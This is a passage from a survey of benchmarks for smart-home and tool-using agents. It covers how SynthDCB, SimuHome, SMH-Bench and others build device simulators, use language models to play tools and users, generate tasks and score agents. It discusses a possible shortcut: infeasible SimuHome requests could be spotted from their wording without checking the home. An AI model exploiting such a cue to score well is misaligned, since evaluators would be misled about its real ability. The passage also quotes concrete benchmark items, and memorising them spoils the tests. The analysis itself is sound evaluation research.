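In SynthDCB, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of what makes each class of device different. Zhu and colleagues call the process "world distillation". For an air conditioner it would go as follows:

1. The model writes a *specification*. This lists the air conditioner's properties, with their units and limits, its functions, with the conditions for using them, and its effects on the room. Automatic checks look for contradictions, such as a function that refers to a property that does not exist, and a further review checks whether the content makes sense.
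2. A fixed program turns the specification into a code template. The template contains the standard parts that every device needs, so this step uses no language model.
3. The model fills in the behaviour, such as what happens when someone selects cooling mode and how the air conditioner changes the room's temperature.
4. The model writes unit tests, which are short programs that check one piece of behaviour at a time. They try valid commands, invalid ones, values at the limits and commands sent while the power is off.
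5. If a check or test fails, the error goes back to the earliest stage that could have caused it, and the model tries again. The number of repairs has a limit, and devices that depend on the failed one have to wait.
6. A program places the finished devices in a world. It picks a layout, distributes the devices among the rooms, gives them permitted starting values and saves the result so that anyone can restore it.

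A new device can inherit from an existing one. To make a cooling-only air conditioner, the model takes the ordinary air conditioner, removes the heating functions and changes the related effects. Of the 54 classes of home device, 18 are variants of this kind.

The composition step produced 60 homes, 40 cars and 30 phones. The homes in the test tasks have between 5 and 22 rooms or other spaces and between 10 and 125 devices. During a task, the clock moves in whole minutes, and at each minute the simulator calculates every device's gradual effects from the same snapshot of the world and then combines them. If the goal is a room condition, the simulation continues after the agent has finished, until at least an hour after the starting time. This gives the room time to cool and avoids the kind of premature check that penalised GPT-4.1 in SimuHome.

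Building the devices took 19.16 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and cost $120, or roughly $1.05 per class. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the same work could take more than a month by hand. However, the $120 covers only adding devices to an existing system. The process also relied on expert-written examples of specifications, code and tests, and on the software that runs the checks.

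The specifications were harder to get right than the code. Only 54 of the 114 classes passed the specification stage on the first attempt, compared with 92 for the implementation stage, and specifications used 56% of the tokens. This is a reason for some caution about the unit tests, because the model bases them on the specification and the code. Suppose the model wrote a specification in which a dehumidifier cools a room. It could then write matching code and a test that the code passes. The tests are good at finding code that departs from the specification, but they can't show that the specification describes real devices correctly.

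Better documentation reduces this risk. In a separate experiment, a brief description of a robot vacuum led to a simulation with a single cleaning phase, while fuller documents led to one that vacuumed and then mopped.

### What the simulators leave out

Wireless devices sometimes respond late or not at all. In HomeEnv and SynthDCB, a valid command takes effect immediately. SynthDCB can advance its simulated clock for each action, but this option is off by default, and the clock never moves while the model is reasoning. An agent could reason for five minutes about a request with a two-minute deadline and still meet it. SimuHome's clock does keep moving, in real time unless someone speeds it up, but its rules for immediate commands don't model valid commands getting lost before they reach a device.

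This makes the tasks easier. An agent that always assumes its commands have worked will do as well as one that checks, and may finish sooner. SynthDCB also undoes partial changes when an operation fails, so an agent never has to deal with a half-finished operation, such as a curtain stuck halfway.

The simulated sensors are similarly reliable. SimuHome copies the true room conditions into each device's sensors at every tick, and queries in SynthDCB read the simulated state directly. Agents in these simulators therefore never need to check whether a reading is wrong or compare two sensors that disagree, though a real thermometer might sit in the sun or have a flat battery.

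HomeEnv, SynthDCB and SimuHome cover documented differences between brands to some extent, but not undocumented ones, such as a lamp that reports the wrong brightness after a power cut. HomeEnv gives each device a product identifier and varies the temperature range between air conditioners. SynthDCB has its inherited variants and can expose only some of a device's properties. SimuHome uses one set of clusters for each type of device. Masood and colleagues' results with rewritten HomeBench commands suggest that even superficial differences can matter.

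On the other hand, a company selling a home assistant could give its agent simpler tools than these benchmarks do. To operate a light in SimuHome, the agent has to identify the right device, endpoint (a functional unit within the device), cluster and command. The company could wrap all of this in one function, which might prevent some of the errors that agents make in SimuHome.

Simulated devices also interfere with each other less than real ones would. In SimuHome, they interact mainly through the air and light of the room they share. One request is to pause a dryer "to avoid tripping the breaker", but the simulated home has no breaker. Seo and colleagues suggest adding one by tracking the total power load, and adding windows that let in heat.

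In VehicleWorld, for example, only one device in the car can use the audio channel at a time, so music, the radio and navigation instructions compete for it, and several functions can change the same volume setting. Yang and colleagues keep such shared properties in one central object that every device has to go through. An agent that starts the radio must therefore consider what else was playing.

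Real requests can also involve several kinds of device. An agent might need to find a time in a message on someone's phone and use it to set the heating. *DevicesWorld* (2026) focuses on tasks like this, in which the information, the actions and the conditions for success may be on different devices. SynthDCB includes homes, cars and phones, but each task involves only one of them.

Finally, neither environment simulates other people changing the home. HomeEnv's transition rule depends only on the agent's actions. SynthDCB's worlds contain people, and an agent may have to report which room someone is in, but the state changes only through the agent's calls, the devices' own processes and the passage of time. In a real home, someone might open a window or turn the heating back up while the agent is working. Without such changes, an agent can rely on what it saw several steps earlier.

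The absence of other people in SimuHome also affects how fair its scheduling tasks are. The simulator does not check scheduled commands in advance, and Seo and colleagues justify this by pointing out that devices on real platforms can change unpredictably before a command runs. Such changes don't happen in SimuHome, which is deterministic and has no other occupants, so it could warn the agent of many failures when the agent submits the schedule. Seo and colleagues propose that a deployed agent should rehearse its plans in an accelerated simulation, which would supply much of the missing feedback. The rehearsal would be less reliable in a real home, because someone might unplug a device before the command runs.

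## Language models that play the environment

SimuHome and SynthDCB need program code for every device. The alternative is to give a language model the tool's description and the agent's call, and have it write a reply the tool might have sent. If an agent calls `set_brightness(device="bedroom_lamp_1", value=20)`, the model reads that this function sets a lamp's brightness and writes something like "Brightness set to 20". No code represents the lamp or works out what the call did.

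*OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses a language model to simulate its tools. The model's prompt contains the rules, a list of tools, a starting state, and notes on how the state changes, for example that the remaining inventory falls after each booking. From then on, the current state exists only in the text of the conversation. The model has to work out how many hotel rooms are left from the earlier calls and replies, whereas a coded simulator looks up a stored number.

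### From missing services to invented ones

In an early example, ToolEmu, Ruan, Dong and colleagues used a language model to imitate tools so that they could look for dangerous behaviour without giving agents access to real ones. They described it in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2024).

StableToolBench used the same idea to replace services that had gone offline. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo each service's documentation and up to five saved replies from the real service. Three annotators who were shown pairs of real and simulated replies from 70 services could not reliably tell them apart, and tended to find the simulated replies more realistic. In a separate check of 50 simulated replies, a human evaluator judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation. Both tests measure whether a reply is believable, so a simulated weather service could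 pass them while reporting the wrong temperature.

StableToolBench's saved replies only suit tools whose answers don't depend on earlier calls, because an agent that repeats a call gets the same reply. Suppose an agent checks a lamp's brightness, dims the lamp and checks again. The two checks are identical calls, so the second would return the old brightness.

Newer systems imitate tools that never existed or for which the builder has no data. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Simia. In the paper's example, an agent looks up an airline customer. The simulator has no customer records, so it invents an email address, home address, date of birth and credit card that are consistent with the reservation already mentioned in the conversation.

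*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to invent the tools as well as simulate them. The model divides a field such as financial trading into narrower areas, then into tasks, and writes tools for each task, with their arguments and error messages. To simulate a call, a model checks the arguments and returns an error if they are invalid. Otherwise it writes a reply that should agree with the *metadata*, a written record of facts about the task, such as a customer's orders.

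The cheapest of these systems is TRUSTEE, which Tang, Huang and colleagues described in April 2026 in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. They used Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to write the tasks, play both the user and the tools, and judge the results. The tools need only names, descriptions and parameters.

### Breadth, cost and accuracy

The main advantage of having a language model play the environment is breadth. Castellani and colleagues generated about 5,900 tools in 100 fields, although they expect to discard about 20% as duplicates or as too error-prone. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on almost 5,000 workplace scenarios involving over 1,000 tools. One model, Kimi-k2.5, wrote the scenarios and played the agent, the tools and the user. If it misunderstands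 what a tool does, it may make a bad call as the agent and then accept that call when playing the tool.

Simulating tools with a language model moves the cost from building the environment to running it. SynthDCB's code cost $120 and runs without a language model, while a simulated tool needs a model for every reply. Each TRUSTEE training run takes roughly 100 million tokens from the simulator, about five times what it took to write all of SynthDCB's devices. A small local model keeps this affordable. On the same eight processors, training Qwen3-8B took 30 hours with TRUSTEE and 170 hours with EnvScaler, which uses coded environments. Castellani and colleagues, who rely on larger models, acknowledge that these can be expensive.

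To measure their simulator's accuracy, Castellani and colleagues had it imitate 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools exist as code. The simulator's replies matched the real output in 151 of 161 calls, or 94%. Most mismatches occurred because the simulator checked for problems in a different order than the coded tool did. In one case, the coded tool reported that an inbox was full, while the simulator reported that the sender or receiver did not exist. The agent would need to delete a message to fix the first error and correct a name to fix the second.

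Small simulator error rates matter more in long tasks. One SynthTools task takes 19 calls. If each reply has a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, all 19 will be right only 31% of the time. The test calls included deliberate mistakes, so an agent that makes sensible calls may get better replies. At 98%, the rate Castellani and colleagues measured when the metadata contained the answer, the chance that all 19 replies are right rises to 68%. Simulator errors could therefore cause an agent to fail a long task.

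These figures cover only the replies. A simulated booking tool can send the right confirmation and still lose track of the booking.

### Testing the reply and the state separately

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested both in *EnvSimBench*, first released in May 2026 and since revised. They let GPT-4o-mini use the tools in environments that EnvScaler had generated as Python programs, and recorded what the programs did. This gave them 400 samples from 167 environments. The call fails in 20 samples, succeeds without changing anything in 80, and changes between one and 12 values in the other 300.

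For each sample, the model being tested receives the full current state s, the tool call a and the tool's code. It has to predict the reply, ô, and list the changes to the state, Δ̂. A program applies those changes to s and compares the results with the true reply o and the true new state s′:

Feedback Match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

Config Match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, otherwise 0

The test measures how well a model can simulate a tool when it is given all the rules. Most simulators have a harder task in one respect. They have no code to follow, since anyone with the code could run it instead, so they must reconstruct the state from the conversation.

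| Model | State correct, no change due | State correct, change due | Reply correct, change due |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 22.7% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 23.0% | 64.3% |

All seven models almost always left the state unchanged when they should have. When something should have changed, they got the new state right in only 10% to 23% of cases. Claude and MiniMax scored low on replies mostly because they often returned the message without the structure that should surround it.

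As with HomeBench, overall scores depend heavily on the mix of samples. Config Match ranges from 32.5% to 42.3% when three-quarters of the samples involve a change. If only a fifth involved one, Qwen3.5-397B would score about 85%.

The models became less accurate as the number of state changes grew, a drop that Liu and colleagues call the "state-change cliff". With one change, the models got between 36% and 72% of states right, and with five changes, between 0% and 4%. The decline is not steady, because some large updates are easy. For example, the models did well on a call that blocks a property's calendar for ten consecutive days, which requires writing the same entry ten times.

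### Silent corruption

The most troublesome errors occur when the model playing the environment gives the right reply but updates the state incorrectly. The agent sees no sign of the error, so Liu and colleagues describe the state as silently corrupted.

The paper reports that when three or more values should have changed and the state came out wrong, the reply was still correct in 50% to 64% of cases across DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Its detailed results for calls with three to six changes imply higher rates of 61% for Gemini, 70% for GPT-5.4, 75% for DeepSeek and 79% for GLM-5. The lower range fits a rate calculated over all calls with three or more changes, including those where the state was right, so the paper may have used the wrong denominator.

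Such an error can affect a score in, for example, a hypothetical smart home with an "away" setting. One call should turn off two lamps, lock the door and lower the heating to 16 °C. The simulator gives the correct reply, "Away mode activated", but does not lower the heating.

| | Before the call | Correct new state | Simulated new state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall lamp | On | Off | Off |
| Kitchen lamp | On | Off | Off |
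| Door | Unlocked | Locked | Locked |
| Heating | 21 °C | 16 °C | 21 °C |

Suppose the user asks for away mode. The agent makes the correct tool call, reads the confirmation and stops. The scorer finds the heating at 21 °C and records a failure.

The same simulation error can also hide an agent's mistake. If the user asked the agent to turn off the lamps and lock the door but leave the heating alone, activating away mode is the wrong choice. This would lower the heating in a real home, but in the simulation the heating stays at 21 °C, so the agent passes. Both cases are failures of outcome validity, and the second would be hard to find because there is no apparent reason to investigate a task the agent passed.

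Some simulators keep no separate state, so the scorer has only the conversation to go on. A judge who reads "Away mode activated" would probably pass the first agent, which is the correct result. But the score then depends on whether the calls and replies look right, and it can't confirm that the heating changed. *Gecko* (2026), another simulator, addresses part of this problem with a separate component that tracks the state, though that component still has to work out each change correctly.

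### How much weight the results can bear

The scoring in EnvSimBench is strict. One call checks a one-time password and should change five values, including the time of the check. Qwen identified all five and got four right, but its timestamp was 34 seconds off. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes, and both models received a Config Match of zero.

No model could have predicted that timestamp, because the program read it from the computer's clock when the call ran. The exact value also wouldn't matter in practice, as long as it was sensible and the simulator used it consistently. Liu and colleagues report that, for six of the models, clock readings and other values created during the run appear in 23% to 28% of the wrong states with three or more changes. By our calculation, if the scorer had ignored these values and the models had got everything else right in those cases, they would have had 30%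 to 42% of the states right instead of 8% to 19%, with most still wrong.

Other errors had nothing to do with strict scoring. In response to a call for an analysis of Toyota's shares, DeepSeek also returned a full analysis of Sony's. In another sample, the state listed a task as "in progress", but DeepSeek replied that it was completed. Some cases are less clear. GPT-5.4, Gemini and GLM-5 all rejected the same wildlife sightings for having invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. Liu and colleagues treat this as invention, but since models from three companies made the same error, something in the sample may have prompted it.

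Several subgroups are too small to support firm conclusions. Only 20 samples involve failed calls, and some of the higher change counts have as few as four samples. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set of 1,300 samples, with 100 for each number of changes from zero to 12. Accuracy also dropped on this set as the number of changes rose, so the small subgroups don't explain the drop. The models got 53% to 81% of states right with one change, 22% to 39% with two and 1% to 6% with five.

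Turning on the models' reasoning, which was off in the main test, made little difference, although its absence seems a serious handicap for following code step by step. Accuracy on changed states rose from 10–23% to 19–25%. DeepSeek gained nine percentage points, and no other model gained more than about two.

Reasoning improved Claude's replies from 12% to 61% correct in samples where something should have changed. Its states were right only 20% of the time, so at least 41% of these samples now had a wrong state with a correct reply, which made the error harder to see.

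Training helps somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 6,230 examples from other environments, and it reached 45.3% overall, slightly above the best of the seven large models. It still got almost nothing right when there were five or six changes. Stronger general models released since the study may do better.

### When plausible output is enough

People who build these simulators reasonably reply that a simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. Guo and colleagues argued in 2024 that a simulated weather service needs to give a reasonable temperature, not the real one. Tang and colleagues make the same case with a simulated report of light rain and 52 °F in Seattle. They care that the agent chooses the weather tool, passes the right city and date, reads the result and answers consistently with it.

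This argument is convincing for lookups. If the scorer checks the choice of tool, the arguments and whether the answer agrees with the tool's reply, the actual weather in Seattle doesn't matter. EnvSimBench also supports the argument, since the models almost never changed the state when a call should have left it unchanged.

The argument fails when a later step depends on what an earlier call changed. For example, an agent that books the last seat on a flight and then tries to book another should get an error. A reply offering a second seat would be wrong, even though it would be plausible on its own.

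Tang and colleagues used tools of this kind to train a model that started with almost no ability to call tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as judge, rated the simulated tools 4.82 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for TRUSTEE's usual tools, which are mostly lookups. But the trained model scored only 1.0% on a test of multi-turn tool use, compared with 7.9% after the usual training. They suggest that the tasks were harder and the range of tools narrower, so errors in the state may not be the cause. Either way, the judge's high rating was a poor guide to how useful the simulation would be for training.

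Infeasible requests are also hard to simulate. When an agent asks about a lamp that the starting state doesn't mention, the simulator has to treat the lamp as either missing or just not described by the builder. SynthTools requires its simulator to return an error for a customer who doesn't exist, but to invent a reasonable reply when a valid call concerns something outside the metadata. A simulator that tends to invent details, as Simia's did with the airline customer, could supply the missing lamp and make an infeasible request feasible.

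Simulated tools can also be too helpful. In one of Simia's office tasks, the real environment returned only a short, fixed error message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the proposed time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage for training, and it may well be one, but in a benchmark it would inflate the score. GPT-4.1 fixed most of its failed schedules in SimuHome once a simulated user pointed out the problem, so such hints can have a large effect. TRUSTEE carries a similar risk because its prompt gives the simulated tools the user's ultimate goal, which a real weather service, for example, would not receive.

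A builder can combine methods, using a language model to write the weather report and ordinary code to keep track of the seats and the lamps. In simple settings, such as HomeEnv, this tracking takes very little code.

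## Generating tasks and the instructions that express them

Most builders of device benchmarks choose a goal that a program can check, then write a request for it, rather than collecting requests from people and working out what would satisfy each one. HomeBench gets its goals by listing every possible command, while SimuHome and SynthDCB sample theirs.

Seo and colleagues set the goal before writing the request because accurate scoring depends on clear requests. Someone who starts with "make the living room cosy" has to decide afterwards which lamps should be on and how bright, and reasonable people would disagree. Starting from the goal fixes the correct answer in advance, but it doesn't ensure that someone reading the finished request would infer the same goal.

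### Three ways to make a task

In SimuHome, a program creates each home from a random seed, so the same seed gives the same starting conditions. It then samples a goal. For an explicit command, the goal is a set of exact values, such as an air conditioner in cooling mode with its fan at 50%. For a complaint about a room, it is only a direction of change, such as lower humidity. For a scheduled task, it is a device setting and the time at which the setting should hold. GPT-5 mini drafted requests from these goals, and two graduate students corrected any that did not match them.

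The requests often sound like goals with a story attached. In one published example, GPT-5 mini had to invent a reason for numbers that had already been chosen. The user wants the bathroom to be comfortable "by the time I walk over", then asks for a fan at 30% in nine minutes and at 40% seven minutes later, and for a light at level 10 in 28 minutes and at level 40 another 17 minutes after that.

SynthDCB's task builders produce more at once. Zhu and colleagues write the step as

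(q, u₀, g, π) = Build(W₀; ζ)

The builder takes a starting world W₀ and a value ζ that fixes the random choices, and returns a structured request q, a plain instruction u₀, a hidden target g and a reference solution π. For the bedroom lamp, u₀ is "For Bedroom Lamp 1, set brightness to 20%", g is a brightness of 20, and π is the series of calls that finds and dims the lamp. All four come from the same sampled facts, so they should agree, and running π tests whether they do. A language model can then reword u₀ in other styles.

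The paper on *SMH-Bench* gives two accounts of how its tasks are generated. According to the main text, GPT-5 first writes a task specification with the target devices and desired states, then turns it into an instruction. According to the appendix, a language model first writes the user's request from a description of the home and a template for the type of task. A second model call then writes a reference answer, and HomeEnv runs that answer and records the resulting changes as the goal.

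The order matters because, in the appendix's version, the goal is one model's interpretation of the request. For the complaint "The room is too dark", the recorded goal is two lights at 80% brightness and a third device, apparently a curtain, fully open. Another agent could brighten the room just as well with different settings. But a model that writes the request first can start from something a person might say, instead of inventing a reason for random numbers.

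### What goal-first generation favours

Starting from the goal favours requests that map neatly onto the functions of the simulated devices. In SynthDCB, the task builder supports a short list of operations, such as reading a property, setting it or starting a timed process. It can't sample device functions that fit none of these, which the specification marks as "custom". For goals such as a room temperature, the builder searches for a working plan but stops after a fixed amount of effort. This probably removes some goals that are reachable but hard to plan for, which would be useful tests of a strong agent.

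People's requests start from what they want. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked people and GPT-4o to come up with tasks. Personal values, such as openness to change, and cognitive style consistently influenced the human tasks. GPT-4o's tasks did not show these patterns even when the prompt described the traits, although they came across as more fun and novel. The experiment was not about device commands, and GPT-4o is now old. Its results are most relevant to SMH-Bench, where a language model helps choose the user's goal. In SimuHome and SynthDCB, a random sampler chooses the goal, so there is no motive behind it.

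More than half of SynthDCB's test tasks (1,354 of 2,560) combine separate requests. One example in the rewriting prompt combines skipping ahead two tracks and lowering the volume on every Bluetooth speaker, reporting the kitchen temperature, and brightening all the living rooms. The builder checks that the parts don't conflict, but not whether anyone would want them together.

People may also be less likely than language models playing users to ask for everything at once. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared the two and found that, in most of its scenarios, people tended to work through a plan step by step, while the models tended to cover everything together.

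### Making infeasible requests

Half of SimuHome's 600 tasks are infeasible, and Seo and colleagues create them in three ways:

- **Missing device.** The program leaves a device out of a room, and the user asks about it or tries to control it.
- **Physical limit.** The user complains that the living room "feels like a sauna", but every cooling device there is already at its highest setting.
- **Contradictory times.** The program samples times that cannot all be right. For example, a user wants the washer and dishwasher to finish by 5:30 p.m., but one of them needs longer.

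SynthDCB also includes requests for values outside a device's range and requests that depend on an earlier step that failed. Of its 2,560 test tasks, 271 (10.6%) are wholly or partly infeasible, a much smaller share than in SimuHome or HomeBench.

In both benchmarks, the prompt warns the agent to expect such requests. SimuHome's mentions that users may get the time wrong or ask for devices that do not exist, and SynthDCB's lists every reason a request can be infeasible. These warnings may be realistic, since a company could give its own agent the same ones. But the scores don't measure how often an agent would notice a problem without the warnings.

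The way builders make infeasible requests can also make them recognizable from their wording alone. In SimuHome's published examples, feasible scheduling requests give only relative times, such as "9 minutes from now". Infeasible ones add a clock time, as in "eight minutes from now, which will be 11:25 AM". If the full set follows this pattern, an agent could object to every request that mentions a clock time and be right without checking the clock.

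The results don't settle whether models use this shortcut. GPT-5.1 caught the contradiction in all 50 infeasible requests for scheduling by time, taking 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 38.4 seconds on infeasible questions about devices. It may have been faster because it used the shortcut, or because checking the clock takes only one call. The clue doesn't help every model. GPT-4.1 failed 44 of the same 50 requests, and in 40 of them it missed the contradiction. Adding feasible requests in which the relative time and the clock time agree would be a simple way to test whether models use the shortcut.

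Seo and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B, a small model, on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1 in newly generated tasks. The model improved more on infeasible requests than on feasible ones. On control commands, its success rate rose from 8% to 30% for infeasible requests but fell from 28% to 24% for feasible ones, a difference of two tasks. On questions about the home, its success rate rose from 32% to 58% for infeasible requests and from 44% to 52% for feasible ones.

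Seo and colleagues explain that infeasible tasks share a structure in which the agent checks the home and then declines. That is a useful habit, and the scores on feasible tasks suggest that the model didn't simply start refusing everything. But if 204 examples can raise a score this much, a high score on infeasible tasks may partly reflect practice with the benchmark's format.

### The same goals in eight wordings

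Zhu and colleagues tested how much wording matters by giving nine models the same 314 validation tasks in eight styles. Only the instruction changed, while the starting world and hidden target stayed the same. The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, three versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows Pass@1, with averages calculated from the nine published scores.

| Style | Wording | Average of nine models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
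|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Sentence generated by rules | 44.1% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| Direct | Plain command using the devices' technical terms | 45.3% | 73.2% | 81.5% |
| Concise | As few words as possible | 44.4% | 71.3% | 80.3% |
| Polite | Courteous and explicit | 44.1% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| Conversational | Everyday phrasing | 42.5% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Distracting | Everyday phrasing with irrelevant asides | 41.7% | 67.2% | 74.8% |
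| Folk | Very informal or regional speech | 40.5% | 61.1% | 71.3% |
| Implicit | Broad intent with details left out | 24.0% | 38.5% | 44.9% |

The two smallest Qwen models scored about 2% in every style, which lowers all the averages and makes the differences look smaller.

Direct wording scored highest on average, but only about one percentage point above concise wording, and it wasn't the best style for every model. Direct instructions keep property names such as `color_temperature`, which the agent also sees in the device's list of functions. Some of the advantage may come from this match, and most people giving instructions at home wouldn't know those names.

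Irrelevant asides, such as a remark that a lamp's design brings back memories of a hotel, lowered scores by 0.8 points on average compared with conversational wording. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 4.8 points, while GPT-5.6 Terra gained 2.3. The rewriting rules forbid asides that change the task or its timing, so the experiment doesn't cover remarks that might be relevant, such as "the baby's asleep in there".

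GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14.4 points lower with folk wording than with the template, even though folk wording keeps every number. Informal language may be harder for models, but rewording can also change what an instruction means. In one example from the rewriting prompt, the original request is to "increase color_temperature by 300" on a lamp. The conversational version asks to make the lamp's colour "warmer by 300", and the folk version also uses "warmer", although a higher colour temperature means cooler light.

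If SynthDCB's scale is in kelvins, as a step of 300 suggests, the task has warm and cool reversed. A higher colour temperature gives a bluer light, which people call cooler. SMH-Bench correctly uses "the warmest color temperature" to mean 2,700, the lowest value on its scale. An agent that understood lighting would fail the SynthDCB task because it would adjust the lamp in the opposite direction from the one the benchmark expects.

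Zhu and colleagues automatically check for details such as the right device and numbers, and "warmer by 300" contains both. The number of affected tasks is unknown and may be small. But the main test of 2,560 tasks also uses conversational wording, so the problem could extend beyond this experiment.

### Why vague requests cost so much

Implicit wording had by far the largest effect. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by 36.3 points compared with the template, and the three GPT-5.6 models lost between 33.8 and 37.6 points. These drops do not necessarily show that the models are bad at understanding what people mean.

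The scorer still requires the details that the vague request leaves out. In one example, the original instruction is to raise the light in every living room by about 100, ending between 780 and 820. The implicit version is only "brighten up all the living rooms". An agent that raised the light to 850 would do what the user asked but still fail. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot satisfy targets whose details are missing, and they exclude implicit instructions from their automatic checks.

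The detailed results suggest that missing information explains much of the loss. With implicit instructions, 99.9% of Astra's tool calls succeeded, so it was making valid calls that led to the wrong result. The share of device settings it got right fell by 22.8 points, from about 98% to about 75%. Its overall score fell much more because, as with HomeBench's multi-device requests, every part of a task has to be right.

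When a task depends on a saved preference, the rules allow an implicit instruction to omit any sign that the preference exists, which leaves an agent little reason to look for it. On these tasks, Qwen3.5-27B passed the memory checks 86.5% of the time with template wording and 18.9% with implicit wording. Judging from the percentages, there were only 37 such tasks, but the drop is too large to be chance.

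Infeasible requests are a useful comparison because the rewriting rules require the language model to keep the missing device or impossible value unchanged, even in the implicit style. On these requests, the tested models' accuracy at giving the right reason fell by only 2.8 points on average, although Astra's fell by 10.7. The preserved details may also be a clue, since an exact number in an otherwise vague request suggests that something is wrong.

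A benchmark can treat vague requests more fairly by accepting any reasonable result, as SimuHome does with complaints. GPT-5.1 scored 80% on SimuHome's feasible complaints and 86% on its feasible explicit commands. The two sets contain different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison, but the gap is far smaller than in SynthDCB.

Another option is to let the agent ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. SMH-Bench allows this, whereas SynthDCB's agents have no function for asking how dim "a little dimmer" should be. In the interactive version of SMH-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.0% on ambiguous requests, nearly as high as its 94.0% on simple commands.

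Models don't always ask for clarification when they can. When Seo and colleagues encouraged GPT-4.1 to ask a simulated user for help with SimuHome's complaints, its success rate rose only from 44% to 50%. It asked a question in just 10 of the 28 tasks it had failed. Some of the difficulty with vague requests therefore comes from the model. The 36.3-point drop on SynthDCB is best treated as an upper limit on how much Astra lost by misunderstanding vague language.

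### How people phrase requests

Even when the goal is clear, language models write differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that in customer-service conversations, only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of human turns. Language models also tended to give all the relevant information at the start. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* likewise found that models took fewer but longer turns and were almost always polite.

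Both studies concern conversations, which leave more room for such differences than a single command to a lamp does. The closest evidence for device commands is Masood and colleagues' test with HomeBench, in which a small model did much worse on colloquial rewordings. But GPT-5 wrote those rewordings, so they too may differ from what people would say.

Builders can add some features of human speech deliberately. SMH-Bench has 50 tasks with filler words, repetition, speech-recognition errors or corrections. In one, the user starts to rename a sensor in the bedroom, then says "no, wait, the living-room sensor". Another 50 tasks involve users who change an earlier request. These test whether a model can follow a correction, but the builders chose how many to include, so the mix isn't evidence of how often people misspeak. In the sensor example, the correction comes immediately and leaves a complete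 request, whereas people sometimes trail off or never notice their mistake.

Casual language can also hide technical instructions. A SimuHome user who wants softer light for evening reading asks the agent to turn on "dimmer light 1" and set it to "level 50". SimuHome measures brightness from 0 to 254, so level 50 is about 20%, which few people would guess. In another published example, GPT-5 mini seems to have confused percentages with levels. The user asks for a light at "80 percent", but the recorded setting is level 80, or about 31%. That request is infeasible for a different reason, so the mistake doesn't affect its score, but in a feasible request it would make a correct answer fail.

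Shared context is harder to reproduce. Someone looking at a television can say "turn that off" and expect another person to understand. In most styles, SynthDCB's rewriting rules allow shorter device names only when the target remains clear. For a separate analysis, Zhu and colleagues used industrial test instructions for a robot vacuum. These include gestures, requests to follow someone and references to places in the room. An agent that receives only text can't see a gesture, so some of these requests would need a different kind of benchmark.

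### Instructions from a model's own family

A model might do better on instructions written by itself or a related model, because the model that wrote them and the model being tested could share habits of phrasing or interpret "a little dimmer" the same way. If so, a benchmark written by GPT models would favour GPT models.

GPT-5 wrote SMH-Bench's instructions and judged some of the answers, but the published scores show no obvious advantage for GPT-5.4. In the interactive version, it scored 79.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models also beat it on ambiguous requests, where sharing the instruction writer's assumptions should help most. GPT-5.4 may still have gained something, since we don't know how it would have scored on instructions written by another company's model.

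SynthDCB's template style offers a slightly better comparison because no language model wrote its sentences. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote most of the device code. If it also reworded the instructions, we might expect it to do better on the reworded versions than on the template, but it did worse on all seven. From the template style to the conversational style, the four GPT models lost 3.9 points on average, while the three larger Qwen models gained 0.5. This is weak evidence against a large advantage from having written the instructions, since rewording changes their difficulty as well as their author.

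A proper test would have several models write instructions for the same goals, then test every model on every set. For a model m and a writer w, the score could be written as

score(m, w) = skill of m + ease of w's instructions + f

where f is the extra gain when m and w belong to the same family. Estimating f requires results from several models and several writers. HomeBench's builders had some of the right material from their trial of model and human writers, but they compared only the quality of the writing. Including human writers in such a test would also show how much all the models gain from instructions that any language model wrote.

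## Language models that play the user

A written instruction is the same for every agent, but if an agent can ask questions, someone has to answer them, and the answers depend on what the agent has said so far. A few device benchmarks include some interaction, such as SMH-Bench, where an agent can ask what a vague request means. But most of the evidence about user simulators comes from customer-service benchmarks, in which the whole task is a conversation.

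### τ-bench's hidden scripts

In τ-bench, each simulated customer has a script that the agent never sees. One script is for Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. In the script, she is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

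In the original version, GPT-4 plays Mei. It sees the script and the conversation, but not the agent's tool calls. The agent can read and change the shop's database, but it can only learn what Mei wants by talking to her. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the agent can't simply do everything she asks.

When the simulator decides that the conversation is over, it writes a stop marker, and a program calculates the score:

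r = r_action × r_output

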